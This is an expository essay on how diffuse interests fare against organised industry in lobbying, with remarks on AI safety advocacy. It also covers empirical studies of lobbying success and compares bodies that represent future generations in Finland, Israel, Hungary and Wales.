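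Wilson thought that diffuse beneficiaries could beat a concentrated industry if their cause was taken up by a policy entrepreneur, someone who invests time and reputation in getting a policy adopted, often for people who have not organised themselves. The best-known example is Ralph Nader, whose attacks on unsafe cars helped to bring about the federal car safety law of 1966. Melnick, following the political scientist Douglas Arnold, explains that Nader labelled votes in Congress as for or against the consumer instead of trying to organise consumers, which would have been nearly impossible. The press spread the labels, and challengers used them against sitting members. After he had done this a few times, the threat alone worried some legislators. Environmental groups copied him by naming a "Dirty Dozen" of legislators with bad records.

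Crediting every victory to an entrepreneur overlooks the talented people who failed, so Wilson's theory is more useful if it specifies what the entrepreneur must do. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* says that an organised group must know its interests, turn them into a practical programme, act together, and reward or punish politicians. The Occupy Wall Street protesters of 2011 failed that test because, despite their passion, they never agreed on leaders or a programme.

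### Who starts a group, and who pays for it

A senator who acts as an entrepreneur already has a salary and a staff, but an outside campaigner needs money before recruiting members who can provide it. The political scientist Jack Walker surveyed Washington associations in the early 1980s and found that most citizen groups had started with money from patrons, such as foundations, rich individuals and government agencies. Two of the best-known American environmental groups, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Environmental Defense Fund, relied at first on grants from the Ford Foundation and others. Melnick cites an estimate that foundations supplied about a third of the budgets of public interest law firms like these.

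Patrons solve the start-up problem, but they can withdraw their support, and they may not want what the beneficiaries want. Walker's theory therefore predicts that causes will succeed if they appeal to people with money to give. These may not be the causes with the most at stake.

Robert Salisbury, in *An Exchange Theory of Interest Groups* (1969), compared starting an interest group to starting a business. The founder puts up time and money, then offers members benefits in return for dues. These benefits could be material, such as cheap insurance; social, such as good company; or expressive, meaning the satisfaction of standing up for something. The group survives only if members think the benefits are worth the dues and the founder earns enough to carry on. Salisbury's main case was the history of American farm organisations.

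Expressive benefits help to explain why people volunteer for PauseAI, because only those who turn up get the satisfaction of protesting. That satisfaction therefore works like one of Olson's selective incentives, and it costs the group almost nothing to provide.

A group can survive for a long time on its supporters' conviction, even if very few people respond to its appeals. The Sierra Club, an American conservation group, grew from 180,000 members in 1980 to about 553,000 a decade later. Only about one American in 450 belonged by then, but the club had a budget of $28 million. Conviction also keeps skilled staff in badly paid jobs. Melnick reports that one Sierra Club employee said of industry's lobbyists, "they're mercenaries and we're true believers". He adds that groups which depend on conviction are almost bound to spread apocalyptic messages and demonise their opponents.

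Salisbury's theory is better at predicting which groups will survive than which will win, because a group can please its members without changing any laws. Members get expressive benefits from taking part, and a lost campaign may provide these just as well as a successful one.

### Allies

Trumbull (2012), in *Strength in Numbers*, argues that scholars have worried too much about organisation. He studied consumer, retail, credit, drug and farm policy in several countries and found that weak interests won quite often. He thinks their main difficulty was convincing legislators that their aims were more legitimate than industry's. They did this through what he calls legitimacy coalitions, in which activists, firms and regulators unite around a shared account of the public interest, such as giving people wider access to something or protecting them from harm. One of his cases is American drug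 policy, where industry got its way less than people commonly think.

Trumbull's theory becomes circular if we judge a coalition legitimate only because it won. To predict outcomes, it needs a sign of legitimacy that observers can see before the vote, such as a regulator or a respected firm joining the activists. Industry can also build these coalitions, and under the theory, the side that attracts the more surprising allies has the advantage. AI safety groups offer protection, while the trade group CCIA promises faster access to AI under a single national rulebook.

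The political scientist Paul Sabatier thought that coalitions formed around shared beliefs and could last for decades. In his advocacy coalition framework, set out in the late 1980s, coalitions include sympathetic officials, researchers and journalists as well as campaigners. He described two coalitions in American air pollution policy, for example, one that put clean air first and another that worried more about the cost to industry. Members change their minds about details, such as which standard to use, but seldom about their basic aims. Large changes in policy therefore tend to need an outside shock, such as an election or an economic crisis, which a coalition can exploit if it has kept going until then.

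In 1995 Edella Schlager objected that shared beliefs do not explain why anyone would do the coalition's work instead of leaving it to the others. This is Olson's problem again, with organisations free-riding on each other.

Bruce Yandle, who had worked as an economist for US regulators, noticed in 1983 that allies don't need to share beliefs. In parts of the American South, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the same bans because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Simmons explains in *Bootleggers, Baptists, and political entrepreneurs* that the Baptists supply the moral argument and press the police to enforce the law, while the bootleggers quietly supply money. Politicians can please both groups. The allies never have to meet, because a political entrepreneur can deal with each separately.

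Lawful firms may also want more regulation of their own industry. Melnick reports an explanation by Robert Leone, who studied how regulation affects competing firms. A new rule may raise the price that every seller gets for a product, but it raises some sellers' costs more than others'. If the price rises by $5, a firm whose costs rise by $3 gains $2 on each sale, while a rival whose costs rise by $8 loses $3. In the contest model above, a firm that stood to gain $200 million from the safety rule would raise the rule's chance of passing from 20% to 50%.

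The best-documented case is the 1977 revision of the Clean Air Act, which in effect made new coal-fired power stations install scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned cleaner coal. Environmentalists won this requirement in alliance with the producers and miners of dirty eastern coal, who feared losing customers to cleaner coal from the West. In the standard history, Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler concluded that the rule was worse for both the economy and the environment than obvious alternatives.

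Melnick thinks the bootleggers are usually the junior partners. The eastern coal producers could not have won without the environmentalists. American makers of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, were slow to back the treaty against them, and Congress later taxed away their windfall profits. A firm can profit from a rule without having brought it about. It may even support a rule that will hurt it, if some rule is coming anyway and the others look worse. Critics who call AI safety advocacy an alliance of bootleggers and Baptists therefore need more evidence than company support for a bill.

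### Disasters

Legislators often ignore a well-prepared coalition for years and then act within months of a disaster. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, 2007) describes how other scholars have built a rival to capture theory on this pattern. In their account, a dramatic event exposes the dangers of an unregulated market, the public is outraged, and politicians respond with new rules. The paper examines the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which is still the basis of American drug regulation.

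In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug against infections. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a poison. Cavers, a law professor who had helped to draft the original bill, reports in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the company's pharmacist checked only the product's appearance, flavour and fragrance. He counted at least 73 deaths. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995), a medical history, puts the number at 105. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recovered nearly all of the 240 gallons sold, but only because the company had mislabelled the product as an elixir, which means a solution in alcohol, when it contained no alcohol.

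Congress passed the new law the following June, but there is little evidence of public outrage. Cavers wrote that the bill never attracted wide attention. As far as he could tell, *The New York Times* put it on the front page once in five years, and then only because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. He blamed newspapers' fear of losing advertising for the lack of coverage. Five months after the law passed, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill.

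The campaign also began before the deaths. Rexford Tugwell, a senior official in Franklin Roosevelt's government, started it in 1933, and Senator Royal Copeland introduced the first bill that June. Cavers thought there was seldom any doubt that some law would pass. The food and drug companies could probably have blocked it, but they feared losing their customers' trust if they did, so they mostly tried to weaken it. FDA's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981) likewise says that most of the arguments were over by 1937, though Congress had stalled, and that the deaths hastened the law.

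Their clearest effect was that Congress added a clause requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The earlier bills had no such clause, and Cavers thought the disaster might well have happened even if one of them had been in force. The reformers kept losing on other questions. In March 1938, months after the poisonings, Congress left drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, which had weaker powers and had lobbied hard to keep the job.

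The deaths helped because the reformers already had a sponsor, a friendly agency and most of a bill, and even then they helped mainly with the one clause that would have prevented them. They were also easy to trace to one company and one ingredient, whereas an AI accident might involve a developer, a business customer and a careless user who all blame each other. Waiting for a visible harm is also a poor plan for people who fear that the first great AI disaster could be irreversible.

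### Public attention

The environmental laws of the early 1970s had much wider public support. Some 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, and within four years Congress had passed major laws on clean air, clean water and endangered species. Legal scholars such as Daniel Farber have called this a "republican moment", a rare period when many citizens enter politics out of concern for the common good and ordinary interest-group bargaining has less influence. The term refers to civic republicanism, not the Republican Party.

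Melnick puts more weight on rivalry between politicians. Senator Edmund Muskie, the leading contender for the Democratic presidential nomination, had made pollution his issue. President Nixon tried to get ahead of him by proposing binding national standards for air quality. Muskie, who had also come under attack from public interest groups, answered with a stricter bill that included the 90% cut for new cars and a 1975 deadline for meeting the air standards. The two explanations are compatible, since politicians have little reason to outdo each other unless they think voters will notice.

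Republican moments are easy to identify afterwards but hard to predict, and they do not last. The political scientist Marver Bernstein warned in 1955 that once public attention moves on, a regulatory agency gradually surrenders to the industry it regulates. The reformers of the 1970s knew this argument, and they wrote detailed rules, strict deadlines and rights to sue into the new laws so that environmental groups and judges could keep pressure on the agencies. Melnick judges that they largely succeeded.

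Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines what happens when voters pay no attention to an issue. Its main case is how several European countries and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of the target's managers. Few voters care about the subject, and the managers' organisations usually got the rules they wanted. Politicians relied on their expertise and left much of the work to informal committees. When voters do pay attention to an issue, that expertise counts for less, because politicians have more to fear from them. A lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council described the same pattern: "When the media pays attention, we win." He said his group lost when the issue was very technical or was decided in private.

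The 1938 drug law is a partial exception, because its supporters won a good deal with little public attention. Salience can also help industry if voters worry more about jobs or foreign competition than about safety. Still, Culpepper's theory implies that AI safety groups will do best while a bill is in the news and worst later, when officials and companies decide what counts as a proper audit or a reportable incident.

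### The conditions for success

| Condition | How it helps | Case | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patron | Pays for the work before there are members | Foundation grants to environmental law groups | The patron leaves or wants something else |
| An entrepreneur | Makes legislators fear voters who are not organised | Nader and consumer protection | Passion without a programme |
| A divided industry | Brings money and influence to the public's side | Eastern coal and the scrubber rule of 1977 | The allies distort the rule |
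| A broad alliance | Makes the demand look legitimate and keeps it alive between crises | US drug policy | Members leave the work to each other |
| A visible harm | Ends delay and adds new protections | The sulfanilamide deaths of 1937 | The law covers only the last disaster |
| High salience | Makes politicians compete for the public's approval | The Clean Air Act of 1970 | Attention fades before officials settle the details |

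## Who wins when interest groups lobby?

Political scientists long tested their theories of influence on famous fights, such as a health reform or a big tax bill. Most lobbying concerns matters few people hear about, so these fights are a poor guide to it. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) instead drew a random sample of the issues Washington lobbyists were working on, then waited to see who got what they wanted.

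### A random sample of lobbying

The team picked organisations from the reports they must file when they lobby the federal government, giving the most active the best chance of selection. It then asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue he or she had dealt with. The 98 resulting issues ranged in scale from permanent normal trade relations with China to how much Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poorer Americans, pays for a social worker's services in a nursing home.

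Between 1999 and 2002 the researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed each issue for about four years. They sorted the participants into "sides", meaning everyone who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together. They identified 214 sides and 2,221 advocates, about 40% of whom were government officials.

| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
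|---|---|---|
| No change in policy | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

About 60% of the campaigns for change had failed after four years. Baumgartner and colleagues estimate that resources explain less than 5% of the difference between winners and losers. When they compared the sides on each issue, the richer one won about half the time (45% to 56%, depending on how they measured wealth). Businesses did slightly better than other groups, and organisations with more members did slightly worse, but no correlation between an organisation's resources and its success reached 0.1, which would account for only 1% of the variation in outcomes.

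Business had a mixed record against organised opponents. It beat labour unions on nine of the 11 issues where they opposed each other. On 16 other issues, it faced citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations, winning nine and losing seven. Citizen groups also took part more often than their budgets would suggest. *Does Money Buy Power* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) reported that these groups made up about 14% of registered lobbying organisations but 26% of the major participants in the 98 disputes.

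The sample leaves out issues so hopeless that no lobbyist was working on them, and it probably undercounts fights in courts and agencies, because the lobbyists the team interviewed dealt mainly with Congress. Four years may also be too short. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, suggested that the success rate might have passed 50% over a longer period.

One of the 98 issues supports this suggestion. In 2000 telephone companies tried to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. They had nearly 100 allied groups, a former White House counsel and no organised opponents, and the House passed their bill with only two votes against. The Senate had other priorities and never took it up. By the next Congress the budget surplus had gone, and the bill no longer had a chance. In 2006, after several courts had ruled against the tax on long-distance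 calls, the government stopped collecting that part of it. The study counts the campaign as a failure. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues have since returned to the 98 issues, 20 years on, to examine whether the sides that won then are still winning.

### Why the status quo has the advantage

The phone companies lost because Congress had too much else to deal with. Congress can take up only a small fraction of the proposals put to it, which helps anyone defending an existing policy. A proposal needs a sponsor, a committee, and party leaders willing to schedule a vote, first in one chamber and then in the other, while its opponents have to stop it only once. In over 40% of cases, the advocates whom Baumgartner and colleagues interviewed complained that they could not get enough attention or support, which is a separate problem from facing opposition.

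Defenders of the status quo also have an easier argument to make. They can say that a proposal may cost more than its supporters claim or do unintended harm, and people tend to give more weight to possible losses than to possible gains. The legislators who control the agenda often wrote the existing policy and are hard to convince that it doesn't work. Most policies also have hundreds of experts around them, so even a clever new argument is usually answered soon.

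Reformers often disagree with each other too. On 22 of the 98 issues, rival sides wanted different changes, while opponents of change almost always formed a single side.

When policy did change, it usually changed a lot. Of the 40 issues on which it changed, 27 saw significant change and 13 saw modest change. Baumgartner and colleagues explain this by friction. A problem has to look serious before Congress will spend time on it, and by then Congress has little reason to stop at a small adjustment. Politicians and lobbyists also watch each other for signs that a proposal is making progress, and many join at once when they think it is. This makes the timing of a victory very hard to predict, which is one reason to keep a campaign going through years without results. On 62 of the issues studied, lobbying began before the team's initial two-year study period and continued after it.

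An issue's prominence was only weakly correlated (0.11) with the amount of policy change after four years, although four of the seven most prominent issues did bring significant change. This does not necessarily contradict Culpepper's view that business loses its advantage when voters pay attention. His theory concerns who gets their way, whereas the correlation measures how much policy changed, and a public outcry can also stop a bill.

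The advantage of the status quo works against most campaigns for new AI safety rules, which would change current policy. Once a law has passed, the same advantage can help its supporters. Supporters of Illinois's SB 315 now have a law to defend, and a federal preemption bill would face the same obstacles in Congress.

### Does policy follow average citizens?

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002 that asked whether people favoured a particular policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people with median incomes and among those at the 90th percentile, their proxy for economic elites. They also recorded the positions of powerful interest groups and whether the change took place within four years.

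They combined the groups' positions into a single score:

ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

F is the number of groups in favour and O is the number opposed, with groups that felt less strongly counting as half. The score is zero when F and O are equal, whether each side has one group or ten.

The paper next estimated how strongly each set of preferences predicted a change in policy, first on its own and then controlling for the other two.

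| Whose preferences | Effect on its own | Effect with the other two taken into account |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The opinion of average citizens predicts policy fairly well on its own, but its effect almost disappears once the analysis includes the affluent and interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that ordinary people mostly get what they want when richer people want it too. Journalists summed this up by calling America an oligarchy, a word Gilens and Page had not used for their findings.

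The main statistical objection is that average citizens and the affluent usually agree. Across the survey questions, the correlation between their views was 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for errors that the two measures shared. Correlations this high make it hard to tell which group influences policy. In simulations where average citizens had about half as much influence as the affluent, the method estimated that they had essentially none in more than a fifth of trials.

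The middle and the affluent took opposite sides on 185 questions, and the middle got its way on 47% of them. *When do the Rich Win*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, found much the same. The two groups agreed about 90% of the time and the rich won 53% of the disagreements, according to a summary by the Institute for Free Speech, which opposes limits on campaign spending. But these figures do not prove that the middle has nearly equal influence. In Gilens and Page's data, average citizens were more likely than the affluent to prefer existing policy when the two disagreed, and existing policy usually survives whoever supports it.

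In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns argued that the middle and the rich can differ in how much they support each policy and still prefer the same one. Suppose that 80% of the middle and 65% of the rich favour one policy, while 45% of the middle and 30% of the rich favour another. The groups differ by 15 points on each policy, but both prefer the first. A government that listened only to the rich would pass the first and reject the second, and so would one that listened only to the middle. Enns found that this pattern is typical, and that policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle and ignored the rich.

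So the survey evidence is too crude to show that average citizens have no influence, but it doesn't show that they have much either. The three sets of preferences together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, and when neither middle-income nor affluent people favoured a change, it still happened 23% of the time. People at the 90th income percentile are also mostly comfortable professionals, so we can infer little from the results about billionaires.

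### How money can matter and still not predict who wins

Gilens and Page found that organised groups have considerable influence on policy, while Baumgartner and colleagues found that groups' resources hardly predict who wins. Both findings can be right if groups often oppose each other.

The contest model used earlier, in which a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, shows why. If both sides spend $10 million, each has an even chance, but a side that then cut its spending to nothing would be certain to lose. Only spending affects the odds in this model, yet a study of only evenly matched fights would find no connection between money and winning. Gilens and Page allow for this by offsetting opposing groups against each other in their score before measuring the effect. Their result applies when most organised groups favour the same side.

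On the 98 issues, the two sides tended to be fairly evenly matched. A rich side usually drew out a rich opponent, and rich and poor groups often worked together. The phone companies, for example, recruited consumer groups and organisations representing Mexican Americans, who had some of the highest long-distance bills. In a dispute over whether to allow cheap generic versions of AIDS drugs for Africa, the drug industry's main trade association faced ACT UP, a protest group with no lobbyists and apparently no paid staff. ACT UP's chances looked hopeless, but it had many allies and the trade association had few, which closed much of the gap. After Congress dropped the proposal from a trade bill, President Clinton put it into effect by executive order.

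One side was far richer than the other on only 19 issues. When the richer side defended existing policy, it kept that policy on six issues out of seven. When it sought change, it won some on five out of 12, or 42%, about the same as the 41% of issues on which policy changed in the full sample. Money thus seems more useful for protecting a policy than for changing one, though 19 cases are too few to be sure.

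Baumgartner and colleagues also estimated how a side's chances of winning over the first two years varied with money and with the position of the president's administration, holding other factors constant.

| Difference between cases | Defenders keep the existing policy | Challengers win some change |
|---|---|---|
| Side's resources relative to its opponents' rise from low to high (20th to 80th percentile) | 76% to 94% | 17% to 32% |
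| The administration joins the opposing side | 88% to 29% | 24% to 6% |

After four years, money no longer affected challengers' chances. The administration's support mattered more than money, although presidents may partly choose fights they expect to win.

A fair-looking record of wins and losses can also hide an unfair system because past lobbying has already shaped the policies that today's lobbyists fight over. At the time of the study, American banks earned fees on student loans while the government guaranteed repayment. Students might win the next dispute over loan terms and still pay more than if they borrowed directly from the government. Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy to a share price, which can rise or fall from day to day around a level that already reflects what everyone knows about the company.

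Money on opposing sides can cancel out, but this helps a diffuse interest only if it has rich allies or somebody has already organised it. Otherwise nobody lobbies on its side, and there may be no issue for a researcher to sample.

### Experiments on access and persuasion

Interest groups mostly lobby and give money to politicians who already agree with them, so it is hard to tell from lobbying statistics whether the groups influenced those politicians or the politicians already agreed. Experiments make this easier to tell because politicians receive the treatment at random.

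*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016) reports an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman ran with a liberal advocacy group, which was seeking meetings with 191 congressional offices about a bill. The prospective attendees were all campaign donors. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were donors, and told the others only that they were local constituents. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors.

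This is good evidence that money buys access, at least for one group and one bill. It does not show whether the meetings changed anyone's vote. Access may matter most on minor issues where a legislator has no firm view and hears from only one side.

Constituents can sometimes change legislators' votes without money. In *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Daniel Bergan described an experiment in which supporters of a smoke-free workplace bill in New Hampshire emailed randomly chosen state legislators. Those who got the emails were substantially more likely to vote for the bill. *Call Your Legislator* (2015), by Bergan and Richard Cole, reported a similar experiment in Michigan, where phone calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill raised the probability that a legislator would support it by about 12 percentage points.

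*The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four field experiments on lobbying in two state legislatures. The lobbying had no detectable effect on what legislators did.

The conflict may partly come from what the legislators heard. A legislator can learn something about the next election from a voter's email or call, but may not from an advocate's visit. Small samples are also a problem throughout this field. Suppose an experimenter divides 150 legislators, about as many as Michigan has, into two equal groups, and the chamber is evenly split on the bill. Even if the lobbying has no effect, the groups will differ by eight percentage points or more about a third of the time by chance. Researchers can reduce this noise by allowing for each legislator's party and past votes, but a study that finds no effect can still have missed a useful one, and a measured effect of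 12 points might really be five.

Even five points would be valuable to a group with many supporters and little money, since calls and emails are cheap. But these experiments concerned state bills that drew fairly little attention. A senator who receives thousands of calls from both sides of a national dispute learns much less from one more.

### Which coalitions succeed, and when business loses

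If the composition of a side matters more than its wealth, groups should gain influence by recruiting the right allies. Maraam Dwidar's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2022) tested this for federal agencies, which must publish drafts of most new rules and invite comments before finalising them. Dwidar collected comments signed jointly by several organisations on a few hundred rules, and measured how much of their language reappeared in the changes between the draft and final rules. Agencies were more receptive to coalitions that included different types of organisation.

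This fits Trumbull's idea of legitimacy coalitions. An official may reasonably think that a proposal backed by a charity, a trade association and a professional body has survived more scrutiny than one backed by three charities. A varied coalition may also know more about how a rule will work. But a shared phrase is imperfect evidence of influence, because officials may have been planning the change already, and varied coalitions may form most easily around proposals that nobody much dislikes.

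The phone companies' campaign also failed, despite its diverse coalition. In the same period, drug companies and AIDS activists, who usually fought over prices, jointly asked Congress for more money to buy drugs for patients without adequate insurance. Each company contributed $5,000 for expenses and each activist group $500, and Congress provided the funding. Both coalitions had unlikely partners and no organised opponents.

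*Interest Group Success in the European Union* (2015), by Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall, compared what more than 1,000 interest groups wanted from about 70 legislative proposals with the laws that resulted, and found business less successful than citizen groups. The main reason is that the European Commission often proposes stricter regulation, which citizen groups and the European Parliament often support. Business then has to defend the existing policy against all three. It did better where there was little conflict and where the Parliament had less say.

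The status quo is easier to change in the EU than in Washington because the Commission controls which proposals start and seldom starts one it doesn't expect to pass. In the American data, too, defenders of existing policy usually lost when the president's administration wanted change. Groups representing diffuse interests may therefore need a powerful sponsor inside government more than they need to match industry's lobbying.

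The European result covers only what happened after the Commission published its proposals. If companies had already persuaded the Commission to drop or soften a plan, the result would leave out that success but include any later defeat over what remained.

### Why influence is hard to measure

An interest group that gets what it wants has succeeded, but it has had influence only if it got more than it would have without lobbying. Nobody can observe what would have happened if it had not lobbied.

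Lobbyists tend to work on issues where they see some chance of success, so a high success rate may show good judgement about which bills were going to pass anyway. Conversely, a company may spend most when it is in danger of losing. Leech and colleagues point out that campaign donations are also hard to connect with any particular vote, because groups often give to politicians who already agree with them or who hold important committee posts, and one donation may cover dozens of issues.

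Stated demands can also mislead. A group that asks for a ban in the hope of getting a warning label will seem to have failed when it gets the label. A researcher who records only whether a bill passed will count the result as a defeat for an industry that failed to stop the bill but got its penalties halved.

Studies of lobbying may miss the most effective kind of power, because it can leave nothing to record. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that powerful people can keep disputes from arising as well as win open ones. Matthew Crenson looked for this in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago adopted air pollution controls in 1949, while Gary, which depended on a single company, US Steel, waited until 1962. Crenson found that the company had hardly needed to lobby, because local politicians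 expected it to object, or feared for the town's jobs, and left the subject alone. A study of lobbying in Gary in the 1950s would have found little. Crenson's comparison is suggestive rather than conclusive, because it is hard to show that Gary would have acted sooner under a less powerful employer.

Several groups usually claim credit for the same victory, so evaluators sometimes ask separately what share of the work a group did (attribution) and how likely the change was to fail without it (the counterfactual). The answers can be very different. Suppose a bill needs 51 votes, and three groups each do a third of the persuading by winning over two legislators who would otherwise have voted no. If the bill passes with exactly 51 votes, it would have failed without any one of the groups, so each can truthfully claim to have been decisive. If it passes with 54, it would have survived the loss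 of any one group, so none was decisive, although it would have failed if all three had been absent.

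## Can people not yet born be represented in politics?

In 1983 the philosophers Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren complained that democracies had no special institutions to represent people not yet born. Ten years later Finland, France and Switzerland set up the first four. A search of the world's liberal democracies in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations* (Rose, 2024) found 25 such institutions, of which 16 still existed.

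Rose counts a body if it has staff, regular access to a government or parliament, and the job of bringing future people's interests into decisions on many subjects. This definition excludes climate councils, which cover one subject, and offices that exist only on paper. It includes councils for sustainable development if their founding documents give future people at least as much weight as living people. Only six of the 25 bodies counted have "future generations" in their names.

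### Who may speak for future people?

Political theorists disagree about whether anyone can represent future people, because future people cannot choose or instruct a spokesman. Rose borrows an answer from Andrew Rehfeld, who argued that someone represents a group when the relevant audience accepts that person as its stand-in. For a future generations commissioner, the audience is the parliament or government that decides whether to listen. On this view, Israel's commissioner represented future Israelis because the Knesset, Israel's parliament, had made rules for choosing him and let him into its committees. This explains how proxy representation can work, but not why anyone should trust it, since an audience can accept a bad representative.

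To become the Knesset's representative, candidates needed a degree in a relevant field and five years' work in it, which excluded most of the public. They also could not have been active in politics in the previous two years. A public committee nominated at least two people, and the Speaker appointed one of them with the agreement of another committee.

The next problem is finding out what future people want. New Zealand's environment commissioner argued in 2002 that their tastes are hard to predict but that they will certainly need food, clean water and energy, according to Krajnyák's *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights* (2023). Israel's commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, said he tried to leave them as many choices as possible rather than work out their specific interests. Sophie Howe, the first Welsh commissioner, was bolder, and her 2020 report set targets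 for housing, mental health and public procurement under the heading "What Future Generations Need".

Hardly anyone doubts that people in 2126 will need clean water, but it is much less obvious what they will need from Welsh procurement rules. A commissioner who claims to know is probably relying on her own politics. Shoham's approach is more modest, but it doesn't avoid the problem, because most big decisions open some choices and close others. For example, a new reservoir secures water for later generations but floods a valley they might have wanted.

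Future people will also disagree with each other. People born in 2050 might prefer cheap energy during their lifetimes even if it means a warmer climate later, and people born in 2200 would have to live with the result. A single commissioner representing both groups has to decide whose side to take.

If a commissioner gets this wrong, only today's politicians, whose decisions she is supposed to check, can dismiss her or defund the office.

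### The democratic case and the elite objection

Supporters of these bodies usually start from the all-affected principle, which holds that a democracy should consider the interests of everyone its decisions affect. A decision to bury nuclear waste affects people for thousands of years, but only those alive now can vote on it.

*The Democratic Case for an Office for Future Generations* (2015), from the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, argues that democracies have never relied on elections alone to oversee those in power. Classical Athens had auditors and overseers, some chosen by lot, to watch its officials. Modern states have audit offices and ombudsmen because politicians can't be trusted to police themselves. Politicians who face an election every few years have a similar reason to neglect the long term, so the foundation wants an independent office to watch for such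 neglect. It cites the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argued that elected representatives should appoint such watchdogs but not be able to dismiss them at will.

Critics worry that the office will give special authority to the opinions of a present-day elite, because nobody can prove that future people disagree. There is some support for this worry in the entry rules for Hungary's first commissioner, who had to be an outstanding scholar or have at least ten years' practice in environmental law. The foundation accepts that such offices could become technocratic and mean little to the public. It also avoids the title "guardian", which it finds paternalistic and often authoritarian.

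The foundation's remedy is to involve ordinary citizens. For example, randomly chosen panels could judge complaints about short-sighted policies or help to run the office. The foundation cites research in which such panels took a longer view than ordinary political institutions.

Citizens' panels would make the office less elitist, but they would still include only people alive today. If a government borrows heavily to cut taxes, even a perfectly representative panel consists entirely of people who get the tax cut. Its members may be generous towards those who will repay the debt, but they aren't accountable to them.

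The elite objection matters more when the office has more power. Well-educated people already have plenty of influence over policy, and an office that only publishes advice adds little to it, because legislators can ignore the advice. But an office that can block a law can overrule elected legislators, so it needs a much better claim to know what future people want.

### Four bodies compared

| Body | Origin | Main powers | Record | Survival |
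|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Parliament, 1993 | Reports and advice | Governments have tended to adopt its responses to their plans | Still running |
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | Knesset law, 2001 | Could propose bills, demand information and delay votes | Reviewed or initiated dozens of bills | Ended after one commissioner |
| Hungary's commissioner | Law of 2007, after a civic campaign | Could investigate, tell polluters to stop and go to court | Over 200 substantive cases a year | A deputy with fewer powers since 2012 |
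| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | Act of 2015 | Advice, monitoring and formal reviews | Better planning in places, but little system-wide change | Still running |

The Finnish committee has 17 members of parliament, from all parties in proportion to their seats. It responds to the government's regular reports on the future, assesses new technologies and picks its own topics, often looking 20 to 50 years ahead. It has almost no formal power over legislation. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024), in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*, attribute the committee's survival partly to this weakness, and partly to support from all parties and Finland's existing interest in futures research. They think it has had a substantial impact, because the government has tended to adopt its responses. This is fairly weak evidence, since governments readily accept advice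 that requires them to change little.

Israel's commissioner had much more power. He could ask a Knesset committee for a reasonable time to study a bill, and the committee's chair might have to postpone the debate. If the law required the Knesset to decide by a certain date, a delay could prevent the bill from passing. The commissioner therefore had an informal veto, and Krajnyák writes that he readily used his bargaining position. He worked on pensions, drinking water, air quality, preventive healthcare and the coastline. Of the institutions that Jones and colleagues studied, his was the only one whose mandate covered risks from new technology, such as genetic engineering.

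His term ended in 2006, nobody replaced him, and the Knesset abolished the commission the following year. Members complained about its cost and said it had too much authority to interfere in their work. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development adds that the office depended too heavily on its commissioner's personality and lost support when he did.

The idea for Hungary's commissioner for future generations came from a civic group, Védegylet. László Sólyom, the first president of the country's Constitutional Court, wrote a draft law for it. By the time parliament created the post in 2007, Sólyom was president of the republic. The commissioner investigated complaints from the public and could tell a polluter to stop. If the polluter refused, the commissioner could ask a court to intervene.

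Accounts differ on how aggressively he used these powers. Jones and colleagues say his investigations often led to legal action, with over 200 substantive cases a year. Krajnyák says he seldom sued polluters or ordered them to stop, because this was thought to be the job of the environmental authorities. Both accounts could be true if he settled most complaints by investigating and making recommendations.

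In 2011 the right-wing Fidesz party, newly in power, adopted a constitution that merged Hungary's four commissioners into one office. The first future generations commissioner, Sándor Fülöp, challenged the change in the Constitutional Court. His post was abolished before the case ended, the new office declined to continue it, and the court dismissed it. Since 2012 a deputy commissioner has been responsible for the interests of future generations. The deputy can't sue polluters and has to ask a superior to take a matter to the Constitutional Court.

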